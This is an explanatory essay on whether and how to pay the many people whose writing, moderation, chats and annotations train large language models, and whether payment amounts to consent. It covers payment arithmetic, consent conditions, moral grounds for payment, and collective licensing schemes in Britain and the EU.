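# Paying the people whose data trains AI, and whether payment amounts to consent

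## Who are the diffuse contributors, and how does paying them differ from asking them?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text that people mostly wrote for other purposes. Developers collect web pages, books, computer code, forum threads and chat logs, then hire more people to write sample answers and grade the model's attempts. Most people whose words were used never agreed to it, and few have been paid. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several ways to pay them, including licences that cover many works at once, levies on AI companies, dividends for the general public, and royalties in proportion to what each person's data contributed. Whether such a payment also amounts to consent is a separate question. Payment and consent are easy to confuse because in an ordinary purchase the buyer pays and gets permission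 at the same moment.

### How people's words reach a model

Developers train a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or a fragment of one) and adjusting itself when the prediction is off. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training, describes this text as a massive portion of the web plus books, code, academic papers and Wikipedia. Much of it comes through Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of billions of web pages, which accounts for 85.3 per cent of one openly published corpus of three trillion tokens.

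After pretraining, a model can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers address this in post-training by showing the model examples of requests with good replies, then asking people to rank competing answers and adjusting the model towards the kind of answer that ranks well. This can take far less data than pretraining. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, annotators wrote about 13,000 examples. Barolo warns that annotators' preferences and cultural norms pass into the model along with their rankings.

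Diffuse contributors are the many people whose work or behaviour is in a model's training data, and whose individual effects on the model are usually too small to measure. Their legal positions differ widely.

A novelist or freelance writer who has kept her copyright can refuse a licence, sell one, or sue if a company copies her work without one. A staff reporter usually can do none of these things, because the newspaper owns the articles, and many scholars sign their copyright over to a journal's publisher. The rightsholder, or copyright owner, is then a company, and an AI developer that wants permission asks that company. Anthropic confirms in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 that it has commercial licences with rightsholders or their representatives. Nobody has to consult the people who did the writing unless their contracts require it.

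Forum users hold, in principle, the copyright in their posts, but nobody buys a licence for a three-line reply, and users typically grant the platform wide rights to reuse their posts when they sign up. Volunteer moderators have even less to sell. They remove spam, settle quarrels and decide what stays up, which makes the text better training material but doesn't give them a work of their own. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, interviewed a moderator they call Sabrina, who knew that AI developers trained on her community's discussions and could do nothing about it except leave. She described herself as "a reluctant participant in this." The study can't show how many people share her reluctance, because it interviewed only twelve people, recruited through researchers' chat groups, advocacy lists and moderators' forums, where people are more likely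 to be aware of the problem already.

Chatbot users supply conversations. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company may train on what people type into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to their privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's listed training data includes chats from users who choose to allow it, and also from users who report a bug or press a feedback button such as the thumbs-up. Somebody who presses a feedback button to complain about a bad answer may not realise that the chat can become training data.

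Paid annotators produce the examples and rankings used in post-training. Some are specialists, such as the experienced professionals OpenAI worked with on data that represents office and other knowledge work. Others do piecework on online marketplaces and may never learn what their clients want the work for.

### What one writer's share would come to

The developers of both models report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the disclosure form. *Motif 3* (2026), the technical report on a model with 314 billion parameters, gives a more specific figure of about 12.5 trillion training tokens. Its developers estimate that the same data would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with other models' vocabularies, because theirs packs common phrases such as "of the" into a single token.

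Take 15 trillion tokens as the size of a corpus, then, and suppose that a writer's collected work runs to one million tokens, roughly 750,000 words or seven to eight novels. If AI companies paid $1 billion into a fund and its managers shared the money out by token, she would receive:

- share of the corpus: 1,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000,000,000 = 1 part in 15 million
- payment: $1,000,000,000 ÷ 15,000,000 ≈ $67

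Someone who had written 20,000 words of forum posts would get less than two dollars. For the novelist to get $10,000, the fund would have to hold $150 billion.

Dividing the fund by token count is a crude rule, because a page of advertising copy earns as much as a page of a textbook. Somebody also has to decide who gets paid for the AI-generated text in all three corpora. A better rule could shift money between contributors but not raise the average, which stays at $67 per million tokens as long as the fund holds $1 billion and the corpus 15 trillion tokens. Any scheme that spreads a fund of this size over everyone will therefore pay most people very little. Asking their permission can still be worthwhile, since a person with a two-dollar share may object strongly to what the model is for.

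### Payment and permission

*Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) offers a clear way to separate payment from permission. In this account, the law first decides who holds an entitlement, such as whether one neighbour may make noise or the other may have quiet. It then decides how to protect that entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts, so the holder can refuse. Under a liability rule, anyone may take or destroy it by paying a price the state sets, even if the holder would have asked for more.

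If a family sells its house to a buyer who meets its price, a property rule applies, and the family could have refused. The government uses a liability rule when it takes the house by eminent domain to build a road. It pays the family a set value, and they have to leave. The family may do equally well financially either way.

A publisher that negotiates a license for its archive with an AI company is selling under a property rule. A law that let developers train on any book for a fixed fee would be a liability rule. Either rule can apply to forum users and moderators only if they have an entitlement, and whether they do depends on the moral grounds for paying them.

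In practice as well as in theory, people can be paid without being asked for permission. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed a woman they call Fiona, who worked as a commercial content moderator. She had a contract and a wage, but she did not realise that her work was training an AI system. Her employer had not asked her about that use. Book authors were offered money in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over the company's copying of their books. PayAuthors' *Did AI companies copy your work?* (2026), the website of a firm that sells reports to authors, dates the final approval of the $1.5 billion settlement to 20 July 2026. Copyright gave those authors a right to refuse on paper, but they ended up roughly where a liability rule would have put them, with an offer of payment for a use that had already happened.

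A company can also ask without paying. A Claude user who agrees to let Anthropic train on her chats has given permission, and Anthropic mentions no payment for it.

### What consent requires

Saying yes does not always meet the stricter standard of consent that has developed in medicine and data protection. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) traces that history. Doctors in the Hippocratic tradition concealed most things from their patients. The Nuremberg Code, written after the Second World War in response to wartime medical atrocities, helped move the profession towards informed consent. Since the 1970s, bioethicists have held that consent requires a patient to be capable of deciding, have adequate information and choose voluntarily. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be given by a clear affirmative act that is freely given,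 specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it at any time.

These two traditions give four conditions for consent. Consent is *informed* when the person understands what the developer will do with the material and what may result. It is *free* when she could refuse without losing something she depends on. It is *specific* when it covers a particular use and each further purpose requires a separate yes. It is *withdrawable* when she can change her mind and the developer then stops using the material.

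These conditions are often stricter than the law. Consent is only one of several lawful grounds for processing personal data under the GDPR, and permission under copyright is different from consent under data protection law. A newspaper can sell a valid licence to articles whose authors have not consented. The conditions also go beyond a property rule, under which a sale can be final even if the seller had only a vague idea of what the buyer intended. A right to withdraw that no contract can remove is closer to Calabresi and Melamed's third category, the inalienable entitlement, which the law forbids its holder to sell.

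The interviews by Ajmani and colleagues show how people can meet one condition for consent but not another. Sabrina, the volunteer moderator, was informed but not free, because refusing meant abandoning her community. Katie, a former annotator on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, was free to turn down any job. But she lacked information, and only began to wonder about the purpose of her work when a task asked her to tag photographs of border crossings. She also said the consent forms were so long that most workers clicked through them, because they weren't paid for the time it took to read them.

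The best case in the study is Falen, who annotates material for a company that makes AI for mental health care. She knows what the system is for, supports it, earns money from it, and can decline a session she finds too distressing. But her right to refuse future sessions does not include a right to have earlier ones removed from the model.

### Consent is not the same as a say

Having a say means having influence over how a model is built or behaves. Contributors to AI can consent without having a say, like a tenant who agrees to the rent but may have no influence over how the landlord runs the building. They can also have a say without a veto, like a voter who has some influence over the local council but can't block its decisions. A Claude user who shares her chats has agreed to their use, but that agreement gives her no part in deciding what Anthropic rewards the model for.

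Ajmani and colleagues describe participation as a ladder, adapted from Sherry Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation. People must first be informed, then consent, and only then can they have agency, meaning they can shape the outcomes of taking part. The order is persuasive as an ideal. One activist they interviewed said that a project can have participants with no control over the technology.

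The ladder is less convincing as a description of how influence works, since people can reach the top without passing through the middle. A public body could ask a cross-section of citizens how a model should treat political questions, and act on their answers, even if none of them had consented to their old forum posts being used to train it. Annotators are hard to place on the ladder. Their rankings influence the model, but they may not control the direction of that influence, because the developer usually chooses the questions and writes the grading instructions.

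### Why generative AI strains the four conditions

Even a developer that sincerely wanted consent would have difficulty obtaining it, for reasons that Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, group into three categories.

Their *scope problem* makes the informed and specific conditions hard to meet. In the simplest case, people do not know that anyone is using their data. Clearview AI built its facial recognition tool from billions of online photographs without telling the people in them, and police forces went on to use it. People who do know still cannot foresee what a model will generate. A voice actor may agree to a synthetic voice for audiobooks, and the same model could then produce hate speech or a political endorsement in that voice. Data also moves between developers. About 70 per cent of the corpus in *Motif 3* came from collections that the chipmaker Nvidia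 had published, so even a contributor who had given Nvidia permission by name would not have known who would train on the data next.

The scope problem rules out informed consent to unlimited use, a narrower conclusion than Pistilli and Trevelin draw when they call informed consent impossible. An organ donor does not know who will receive her kidney, but few people think this voids her consent. She knows the kind of use and its limits. Someone can still give informed consent to audiobooks alone, provided that the developer can restrict the model to that use. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and two AI voice companies have tried to do something similar through agreements that let performers opt in or out and give them some control over how companies use their voices, though it is unclear how well this protects them.

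The *temporality problem* mainly affects withdrawal. Training spreads a text's influence across a model's parameters, and removing it reliably means retraining without that text, which is slow and expensive. Unlearning methods aim to be a cheaper alternative, but they do not yet solve this at scale. The problem also weakens specificity, because developers keep adjusting a model after the contributor has said yes, and its outputs spread across the web and become training data for later models. Pistilli and Trevelin call this drift "consent decay". Withdrawal still has some force, because a developer can leave the data out of its next model even if it cannot fully remove the data from the current one.

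The *autonomy trap* concerns freedom, and it is the hardest of the three to pin down. People who agree to the use of their data may be helping to build systems that later narrow their own choices. Borrowers' financial histories train the lending models that later sort them by risk, and an artist's pictures may train a system that imitates her. Nobody can appreciate these effects when they agree, so the trap also makes it harder for consent to be informed. But a choice can be free even if it has drawbacks later, as taking out a mortgage does.

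The problem is more serious for diffuse contributors than for the actor or the artist, because refusing to contribute leaves them facing much the same model. Pistilli and Trevelin do not stress this reason. An actor who refuses to record her voice keeps it largely out of the product. But a borrower who withholds her records still faces a lending model trained on everybody else's, and a forum user who deletes all her posts will find much the same chatbot the next day.

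## Why might contributors be owed anything?

A forum user may have a claim on a company that trains a chatbot on her posts, even if the chatbot would be the same without them. What she can claim depends on the reason. She might deserve a wage because writing is work. She might deserve what it would cost to replace her text, or a share of the returns on a body of writing that everybody built. If she loses her job to the chatbot, she might deserve compensation. Or she might object that nobody asked her, in which case payment may not be what she wants. One person can have all of these claims, but they differ in who should be paid and how much, and only some include a right to refuse.

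### Writing as work

In *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and four colleagues argued that people should earn a wage for their data. They said technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that belongs to whoever collects it. Treating it as labour, they argued, would let the people who produce it bargain over the price and give them a reason to produce better data. One of the five, the economist Glen Weyl, developed the idea with the law professor Eric Posner in their book *Radical Markets* (2018). Another, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, calls his version "data dignity". He wants people to stay connected to the digital things they make, so that a system can credit, and sometimes pay, the people who contributed most to a result.

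On this view, moderators and forum users have a claim even if they own no copyright, because their effort made the model better. The right amount is what they could get in a market where they had some bargaining power, and they have little now. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value goes to aggregators, the companies that hold other people's material. Reddit's deals were worth $203 million, and the volunteers who wrote the posts got none of it.

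If data is labour, companies ought to ask contributors' permission, since workers agree to a job before they start and can quit. Contributors might also be owed some influence. Hanlin Li, Nicholas Vincent and two colleagues, summarising their paper on data labour for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, object that the public can rarely shape how companies use the systems it helped to make.

The labour argument is harder to apply to most diffuse contributors, because they were not working for an AI company. Somebody who wrote a long forum answer about boiler repair in 2014 did it for nothing, to help the person with the broken boiler, and paying her now can't encourage her to write what she has already written. The argument is most convincing for annotators, who work at a developer's request, and for future data, where an offer of pay might produce something better. To justify back pay, it must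 also assume that a company that profits from somebody's effort owes her part of the profit even if she expected none. People don't accept that in every case. For example, a guest who gives a restaurant owner a good recipe at a party has no claim on the restaurant's takings.

### The cost of writing it all again

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what developers would have to pay if none of their training text existed and they had to commission it. They assumed that workers write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about $2.14 per thousand words. For the corpus of 15 trillion tokens in the earlier example, the same assumptions give:

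- the whole corpus: 11.25 trillion words, or 6.25 billion hours of typing ≈ $24 billion
- the novelist with 750,000 words: 417 hours ≈ $1,600
- the forum user with 20,000 words: 11 hours ≈ $43

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training sets of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. For every model, the text would cost more than the training run, typically 10 to 1,000 times as much. The ratio was 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. The DeepSeek ratio is so high in large part because the model was cheap to train. The wage assumptions are deliberately low. At the same rates, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, whereas its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition before printing.

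This is good evidence that far more human effort went into the text than into the training runs, but it is weaker evidence of a debt. Many of the writers have already had some reward, because newspapers paid their reporters and forum users got answers to their own questions. Under this method, each developer also owes the cost of the whole corpus, so ten companies that train on the same web page together owe ten times what it cost to write. A developer facing such a bill would have trained on less text, or on better text, instead of paying it. Replacement cost is closer to the most a sensible buyer would offer, since a buyer asked for more could commission new text instead.

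Kandpal and Raffel accept that few companies could pay. For eight of the ten companies they looked at, the estimated cost of the training data exceeded a tenth of annual revenue, and for three it exceeded the full year's revenue. They suggest royalties as a possible alternative, because companies would owe them only as money comes in.

A government could set a replacement price without asking any writer, so such a price suits a liability rule. But Kandpal and Raffel write that any real transaction would also need active and enforceable consent from everyone involved. They point out a practical obstacle too, which is that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them or where to send the money.

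### A return on what everybody built

Vincent wrote elsewhere that OpenAI had not built GPT-3, one of its early models, alone, because millions of people had helped by writing, posting and voting on content. That could justify paying each of them a separate wage, but it may make more sense to treat the whole stock of writing as common property and share the return on it, because a novelist's million tokens depend on her teachers, the books she read and a language she did not invent.

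RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from a group that campaigns for the ideas in *Radical Markets*, distinguishes two kinds of claim. Someone whose particular work trained a model has a narrow claim to a stake in it. The public has a broader claim, because it bears AI's risks without sharing in the gains. Everyone would have this broader claim, including people who have never posted anything. Equal shares would be the obvious starting point, and the total would depend more on politics than on how much anyone had written.

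Developers' own arguments lend this view some support. Music publishers have sued Anthropic over song lyrics, and in a September 2026 reply the company said that training a general-purpose model required it to collect essentially all publicly available text, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). If the company needed nearly all of that text, it can't easily credit its success to a few suppliers.

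Still, people may normally use common property for free. Nobody pays to use Euclid's geometry, and training a model on a web page doesn't use up the page. The best reply is that developers charge for access to what they made from the commons. But drug companies also sell products that rest on public research, and governments deal with that through taxes and prices, not by paying royalties to the public. If the commons argument justifies payments from AI developers, it probably justifies them from much of the economy.

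This approach doesn't require individual permission. A legislature could decide on everyone's behalf what the return should be, and a poet who wants no part in AI would have one vote like anyone else.

### Compensation for lost work

*Consent and Compensation* (Pasquale and Sun, 2024) discusses authors, journalists and other creative workers whom generative AI may push out of the market. A claim based on this harm belongs to whoever loses income, and the amount owed is the income lost. These people overlap only partly with those who supplied the data. An illustrator whose pictures no developer copied can lose clients to an image generator as fast as one whose whole portfolio was used to train it. A dermatologist who spent years answering questions online may have contributed a great deal to a model's training without losing any income.

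Asking for permission does little to protect illustrators' income, because an illustrator who refuses still has to compete with the image generator. One whose work was used to train it without her knowledge has an extra grievance, but she has lost the same income as one who refused.

Losing out to a competitor does not usually entitle anyone to compensation. In his *Order on Fair Use* in the *Bartz* case (2025), Judge William Alsup compared the authors' fear of competing books to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Pasquale and Sun argue that this competition may be unfair, because the models depend on the work of the people they displace and most AI companies have not paid for it. This claim relies on the labour argument. Without it, the harm of displacement is a reason to help everyone who loses a job to AI, whether or not their work is in the training data.

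Anthropic's recent proposals are of this kind. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* raises the possibility of basic income, sovereign wealth funds and shared equity if AI causes unprecedented unemployment. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, has suggested funding a basic income through taxes on "relevant companies". A displaced bus driver would qualify on the same terms as a displaced translator.

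### Taking without asking

If a neighbour borrows your car overnight without asking and returns it washed, with a full tank, you can still complain, even though you have lost nothing and may have gained. Some contributors likewise object that AI companies trained on their work without asking. Their complaint does not depend on how much their text was worth or what the company earned from it, and they would have no such complaint if they had freely agreed to unpaid use.

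It is unclear how much money would settle such a complaint, or whether any amount would. Dan Cohen, who writes the newsletter *Humane Ingenuity*, suspects that most authors, including those who sued Anthropic, want recognition and respect more than extra pay. That is a guess, not a survey finding, but an apology or a deleted file would make more sense as a remedy for this complaint than for unpaid wages.

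Courts recognise a narrower version of the complaint. Bloomberg Government's *An Anthropic Deal Won't Jeopardize the Affordable AI Future* explains that in *Bartz*, Alsup held that training on the books was fair use, meaning that American copyright law required no permission, but that downloading pirated copies was not. The settlement therefore pays for the downloads. The court's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement* puts it at about $3,000 per work before costs, regardless of how much the model learned from each book.

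### Anthropic's 2021 memo

In the summer of 2021, a few months after Anthropic was founded, its leaders were reading an internal memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers". The memo later became public as an exhibit in *Bartz*, probably after the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) rejected many of Anthropic's requests for secrecy that January. The order does not mention the memo by title.

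RadicalxChange's essay describes a memo whose author thought that a few large companies were using the labour of scattered people to train models, keeping the profits and "in the long run making the human labor obsolete". The author expected that, if nothing changed, AI companies would become more unpopular but keep taking data, and creators would get angry and try to wall off their work. Governments would then crack down, probably on AI in general rather than on this issue in particular.

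The proposed remedy was to give the people whose data trained a model a share of its profits. Each model would work like a small corporation in which contributors held equity in proportion to what they had put in, "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant these stakes voluntarily at first, and the practice would then become a norm and eventually a legal right.

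In his margin notes, Amodei wrote that he thought the industry might reach a similar arrangement by itself, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and he hoped to avoid that by proposing it at the outset. RadicalxChange's March 2026 newsletter, *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity*, quotes him as worrying about "collective action problems or blunt government action". RadicalxChange explains that the collective action problem arises because a company that pays for data takes on a cost that its rivals avoid by training on the same material for free. Andy Jones, a researcher at Anthropic, compared the economics to farming and forestry, where many suppliers provide an essential input and the structure of the market stops any one buyer from taking all the value.

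Accounts of who wrote the memo conflict. The March newsletter credits the framework to Amodei. A February 2026 column for the software vendor Glide Publishing Platform, relying on the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex, also credits him and quotes the profit-sharing proposal as his own words. An article on The Living Library refers to documents from Amodei and the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah. RadicalxChange's later essay says that the author is unknown and that Amodei, Olah and Jones wrote notes in the margins. This is the most careful account because it separates the text from the comments, and it would explain the others if their writers mistook a commenter for the author. Amodei can safely be credited with marginal notes, but not with the diagnosis or the proposal.

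The memo combines several reasons for owing people something. It describes the problem in terms of both labour and lost jobs, but its remedy goes only to people who contributed data, so a displaced worker who had supplied none would get nothing. It hardly mentions permission. In RadicalxChange's account, contributors receive a stake, but the account doesn't mention a right to keep their work out. It doesn't mention voting either, though company shares often carry votes, which could have given contributors a say.

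RadicalxChange, which has campaigned for data dignity for years, welcomed the memo as vindication. The memo is stronger evidence that senior people at Anthropic took the idea seriously than that the company intended to act on it. According to the *Order on Fair Use*, Anthropic downloaded pirated books from Library Genesis in June 2021, around the time the memo was circulating. No AI company has since adopted the scheme. The blog post *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock market prospectus defends its use of training data as fair use.

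### Fair learning

The best-known legal argument against payment is *Fair Learning* (2021), by the law professor Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something but leaves the facts and ideas free for anyone to use. Lemley and Casey argue that machine learning systems usually copy works to get at those facts and ideas, and that such copying should normally count as fair use. For example, the software in a self-driving car trains on photographs of stop signs to learn what a stop sign looks like, and the photographer's choice of light is irrelevant to that. Lemley and Casey also argue that because a training set can contain millions of works with different owners, a duty to license each one would stop the training without getting the owners paid. They are less comfortable with systems that copy works for their expression, such as one built to imitate a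 particular songwriter.

The argument is strong against the claim that copyright already requires payment for training. Its practical part has weakened since 2021, because developers now buy licences to large archives. It also doesn't rebut most of the other grounds for paying contributors, since governments tax many lawful activities and a person can reasonably resent a use that the law allows.

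Many people make a similar point without appealing to the law, by comparing a model to a human reader. Kandpal and Raffel present the comparison fairly, although they reject its conclusion. In their example, a software engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, uses it to make her company's products much faster, and gets a promotion, but nobody thinks she owes the blogger part of her raise.

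The example works because of what the blogger gets in return. He wrote for readers like her, she might recommend him or correct his mistakes, and next month she may write a post that he learns from. She also can't take away all his readers by answering every question about Rust for millions of people at once. When a company's model learns from the post, most of that exchange disappears, however closely the model's learning resembles hers. The comparison is a stronger objection to royalties for each use, since nobody wants people to have to pay for every idea they pick up. It is a weaker objection to taxes, because the engineer pays tax on her raise.

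### Contributions too small to notice

A blunter reply is that each contribution is worth almost nothing. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, said in September 2024 that creators and publishers "tend to overestimate the value of their specific content" in AI training. He added that if they demanded that Meta stop using their content, it would stop, and the outcome would hardly change (quoted in Willison 2024).

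Zuckerberg is describing what researchers call the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model when its developer retrains it without one item. For a single forum user that effect is surely close to zero. But the sum of many such effects can badly understate what the contributors achieved together. Suppose that *N* people supply equal amounts of text and that the value of the model is

V(N) = k × N^0.1

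where *k* is a constant. The exponent is only an illustration, but the shape is realistic, since more data helps by less and less. Here, doubling the text raises the value by about 7 per cent. The last person to join adds roughly 0.1 × V(N) ÷ N. If the developer pays all *N* people that amount, it pays out a tenth of the model's value and keeps nine-tenths, although with no contributors the value would be zero.

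Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand wounded men lying in the desert, intensely thirsty. A thousand other people each have a pint of water they can pour into a cart, which will share the water equally among the men. Each pint gives each man an extra thousandth of a pint, too little for him to notice. If everyone keeps her pint because she reasons that it makes no difference, the men stay thirsty. Parfit argues that this reasoning is mistaken, because an act can matter morally as part of a set of acts that together help or harm people, even if nobody could perceive the effect of that act alone.

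Even if each contribution is negligible, the contributions together may not be. Anthropic's statement that it needed essentially all public text is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are negligible together. The sealing order for exhibits in *Bartz* lists a financial model for valuing tokens from different sources and describes an employee's remark that books are better than web content. The company evidently thought it could value whole categories of text, if not one person's posts.

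In the same chapter, Parfit also rejects the view that each person's contribution is her share of the total, which is a problem for anyone who wants to divide a model's value equally among its contributors. If four people are enough to lift trapped miners to safety, a fifth who joins them has not saved a fifth of the miners. She has added nothing, and should have gone to help somebody else. Some training text is like the fifth rescuer, since the model could have learned the same thing from many other pages. A model also needs chips and engineers, so the fact that it would be worthless without its data does not show how much of its value the contributors should get.

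Parfit was also writing about what people ought to do, not what they deserve to be paid. The people with water knew about the thirsty men, while the woman who explained boiler repair had no idea that she was helping to build a chatbot. His argument shows that tiny contributions can matter, but one of the grounds for payment is still needed to show that contributors are owed money. Even then, an individual's payment may be very small, like the novelist's $67.

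If leaving out one person's writing would hardly change the model, as Zuckerberg says, then the developer loses little by leaving it out when that person asks. It would lose much only if people refused on a large scale.

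## How do collective licences work, and whose permission do they rest on?

Copyright owners can join a collecting society, usually a non-profit, which gathers permission from many owners, sells one licence for all their works, called a collective licence, and shares out the fee. For example, a nightclub in the United States can't contact every songwriter whose work it plays, so it buys licences from societies such as ASCAP and BMI, which pay the songwriters.

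A collecting society gets its authority from mandates, the contracts in which its members allow it to license particular uses of their work. It can't grant more permission than its members gave it, unless a law extends the licence to non-members. So whether a collective licence carries anyone's consent depends on who signed the mandates and what they thought they were agreeing to.

### One licence, from mandate to payment

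In Britain, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents writers and Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents publishers. Both are members of the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which sells the licences.

Collective licensing is routine for photocopying and similar uses. Organisations pay the CLA for permission to copy published work, and ALCS passes on the writers' share. A writer joins ALCS for a one-off £36, which it takes out of her first payment. ALCS says it has more than 130,000 members and paid out £46 million this year. In September 2026 it shared £12.4 million among 31,569 members, an average of £394, so about three-quarters of members got nothing in that round.

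Since 1 May 2025, the CLA's new and renewed licences for companies and public bodies have let staff put published work into AI prompts, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025). An analyst can paste an article into a chatbot and ask for a summary, though the licence limits what she can do with the result.

Training a model needs a separate licence, which has taken longer. ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025) announced the plan in April 2025, and the CLA aimed to launch in the third quarter of that year. In October, ALCS (2025) was still describing a pilot in preparation. Publishers began to opt in only in March 2026 (Tobitt, 2026, *New AI licensing scheme to help smaller publishers strike deals with platforms*).

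The scheme is voluntary and open to any publisher, including non-members of PLS. According to Wiggin's *AI and Publishing*, the publisher chooses which works to include and what uses to allow. It can permit training, fine-tuning (further training an existing model on a smaller set of material) or retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up documents while it answers a question. The publisher then supplies the text for an online store that the CLA has built, and AI companies pay the CLA for access. The CLA's Serena Dederding told a UK parliamentary committee that the licence would cover only text.

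Holloway's *News Summary*, which described the scheme for self-published authors, who can take part through ALCS, reported that about 250 publishers were opting in. As of early December 2026, though, there is no public sign that an AI company has bought the licence or that anyone has received money from it. PLS's notes on a publishing conference that autumn, *IPG Autumn Conference 2026*, still called collective licensing "a possible route". There could be a buyer the public doesn't know about, since PLS's chief executive, Tom West, told Tobitt that many AI deals come with non-disclosure agreements. But a society that wants more customers has good reason to announce its first one.

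Without a public price, the payment to a writer can only be guessed at. Suppose that an AI company paid £10 million, the societies kept a tenth for their costs, authors and publishers split the rest evenly, and every ALCS member took an equal share:

- authors' half: (£10,000,000 − £1,000,000) ÷ 2 = £4,500,000
- each of 130,000 members: £4,500,000 ÷ 130,000 ≈ £35

That is a pound less than the joining fee. A real distribution would be less equal, and a specialist author might do much better.

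### The publisher's yes and the author's

In the UK scheme, permission comes mainly from publishers. They choose which works to include and which uses to allow, and PLS built the scheme around their answers to a consultation. According to the trade body PPA, the consultation ran until 22 August 2025 and was for publishers registered with PLS that license their content through the CLA.

Publishers Weekly's *U.K. Authors Weigh In on AI Licensing in New Survey* reports that 13,574 members of the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) answered its survey, and that 77 per cent did not know whether anyone had used their work to train AI. Among those who knew it had happened, only 7 per cent had given permission. Some 81 per cent said they would welcome a collective licence, which ALCS later cited as a reason for developing one.

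That support came with conditions. In the same survey, 91 per cent wanted developers to ask permission, and the press release *Only 7% of authors have given permission for AI to be trained* adds that 72 per cent expected to be able to opt out of any scheme. About a tenth of the membership responded, and writers with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to reply. The survey is good evidence that many writers would accept a licence on decent terms, but it doesn't give a society permission to license the work of those who answered, let alone the nine-tenths who didn't.

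A novelist may have joined ALCS twenty years ago to collect photocopying money. Her mandate may be broad enough for a lawyer to argue that it covers AI training, since training involves copying. But she could not have been informed about a use that did not yet exist, and she did not specifically agree to it. The European Union's 2014 directive on collecting societies similarly requires rights holders to consent specifically to each category of rights that a society manages for them. A society that wants real consent from its older members has to ask them about AI training.

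### Why a developer might not buy

West gave Tobitt three reasons to expect AI companies to buy licences. More websites are blocking the programs that copy their pages, so good text is getting scarcer. Lawsuits make a licence look like the cheaper option. And AI companies are starting to see that they can't keep cutting off the income of writers whose work they need.

The legal reason for buying a licence is probably the most important, but it is uncertain. Companies rarely pay for permission they do not need, and under the *Bartz* ruling an American developer does not need permission to train on lawfully bought books. PLS counts more than 55 AI lawsuits connected with publishing, so other courts may decide differently.

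British law has not settled the matter either. In March 2026 a House of Lords committee urged a "licensing-first" policy and rejected both a broad new exception for commercial developers and an opt-out system, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In September, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, said the country was no further forward than two years earlier (ALCS, *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP*, 2026).

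### Covering people who never joined

A collecting society will always miss some copyright owners. Nordic countries have long dealt with this through extended collective licences. A society that represents a large share of the owners in a field sells a licence, and the law extends it to similar works by owners who never joined, unless they opt out.

Suppose that 9,000 of a country's 12,000 illustrators belong to a society, which sells a developer a licence to train on illustrations by all 12,000. The other 3,000 can claim a share of the fee or tell the society to exclude their pictures. The licence covers the pictures of everyone who doesn't opt out, including illustrators who have never heard of it.

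A 2019 EU directive lets member states extend a collecting society's licence to owners who are not members. The society must be properly representative, treat non-members and members equally, publicise the licence beforehand, and let owners opt out easily at any time. States may use this method only where asking each owner individually would be impractical.

AI training seems to fit that description well, but not all creators have welcomed the idea. Spain's culture ministry drafted a decree on extended licences for AI in late 2024 and withdrew it early in 2025 after artists' groups objected. For someone who does not want her work in a model at all, a law that treats her silence as consent is hardly better than a company using her work without asking.

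Lawyers in the Nordic countries disagree about whether the collecting societies' AI licences are proper. *Licensing works for AI* (Still, 2026) examines whether the societies may extend their licences to uses that copyright exceptions already allow. EU law lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved that right. Research organisations may do so even if the owner has reserved it. According to Still, who advises Finland's finance ministry on legal affairs, it is obvious that uses clearly within such an exception need no permission. On that view, a customer who buys a licence for one of these uses is paying for permission they don't need.

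It remains uncertain, as Still acknowledges, how far the exceptions cover the training of generative models. An owner in the EU may therefore have to opt out, by reserving her rights in machine-readable form, before a collecting society has anything to license on her behalf.

Old mandates are also a problem when the society speaks for non-members. Its right to do so rests on its claim to represent their field, which it proves by counting its members. If those members signed up for photocopying and broadcasting, the count is little evidence of whether illustrators as a group want to license AI training, and the 3,000 non-members are bound by an agreement that the 9,000 members may never have considered.

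### Direct deals

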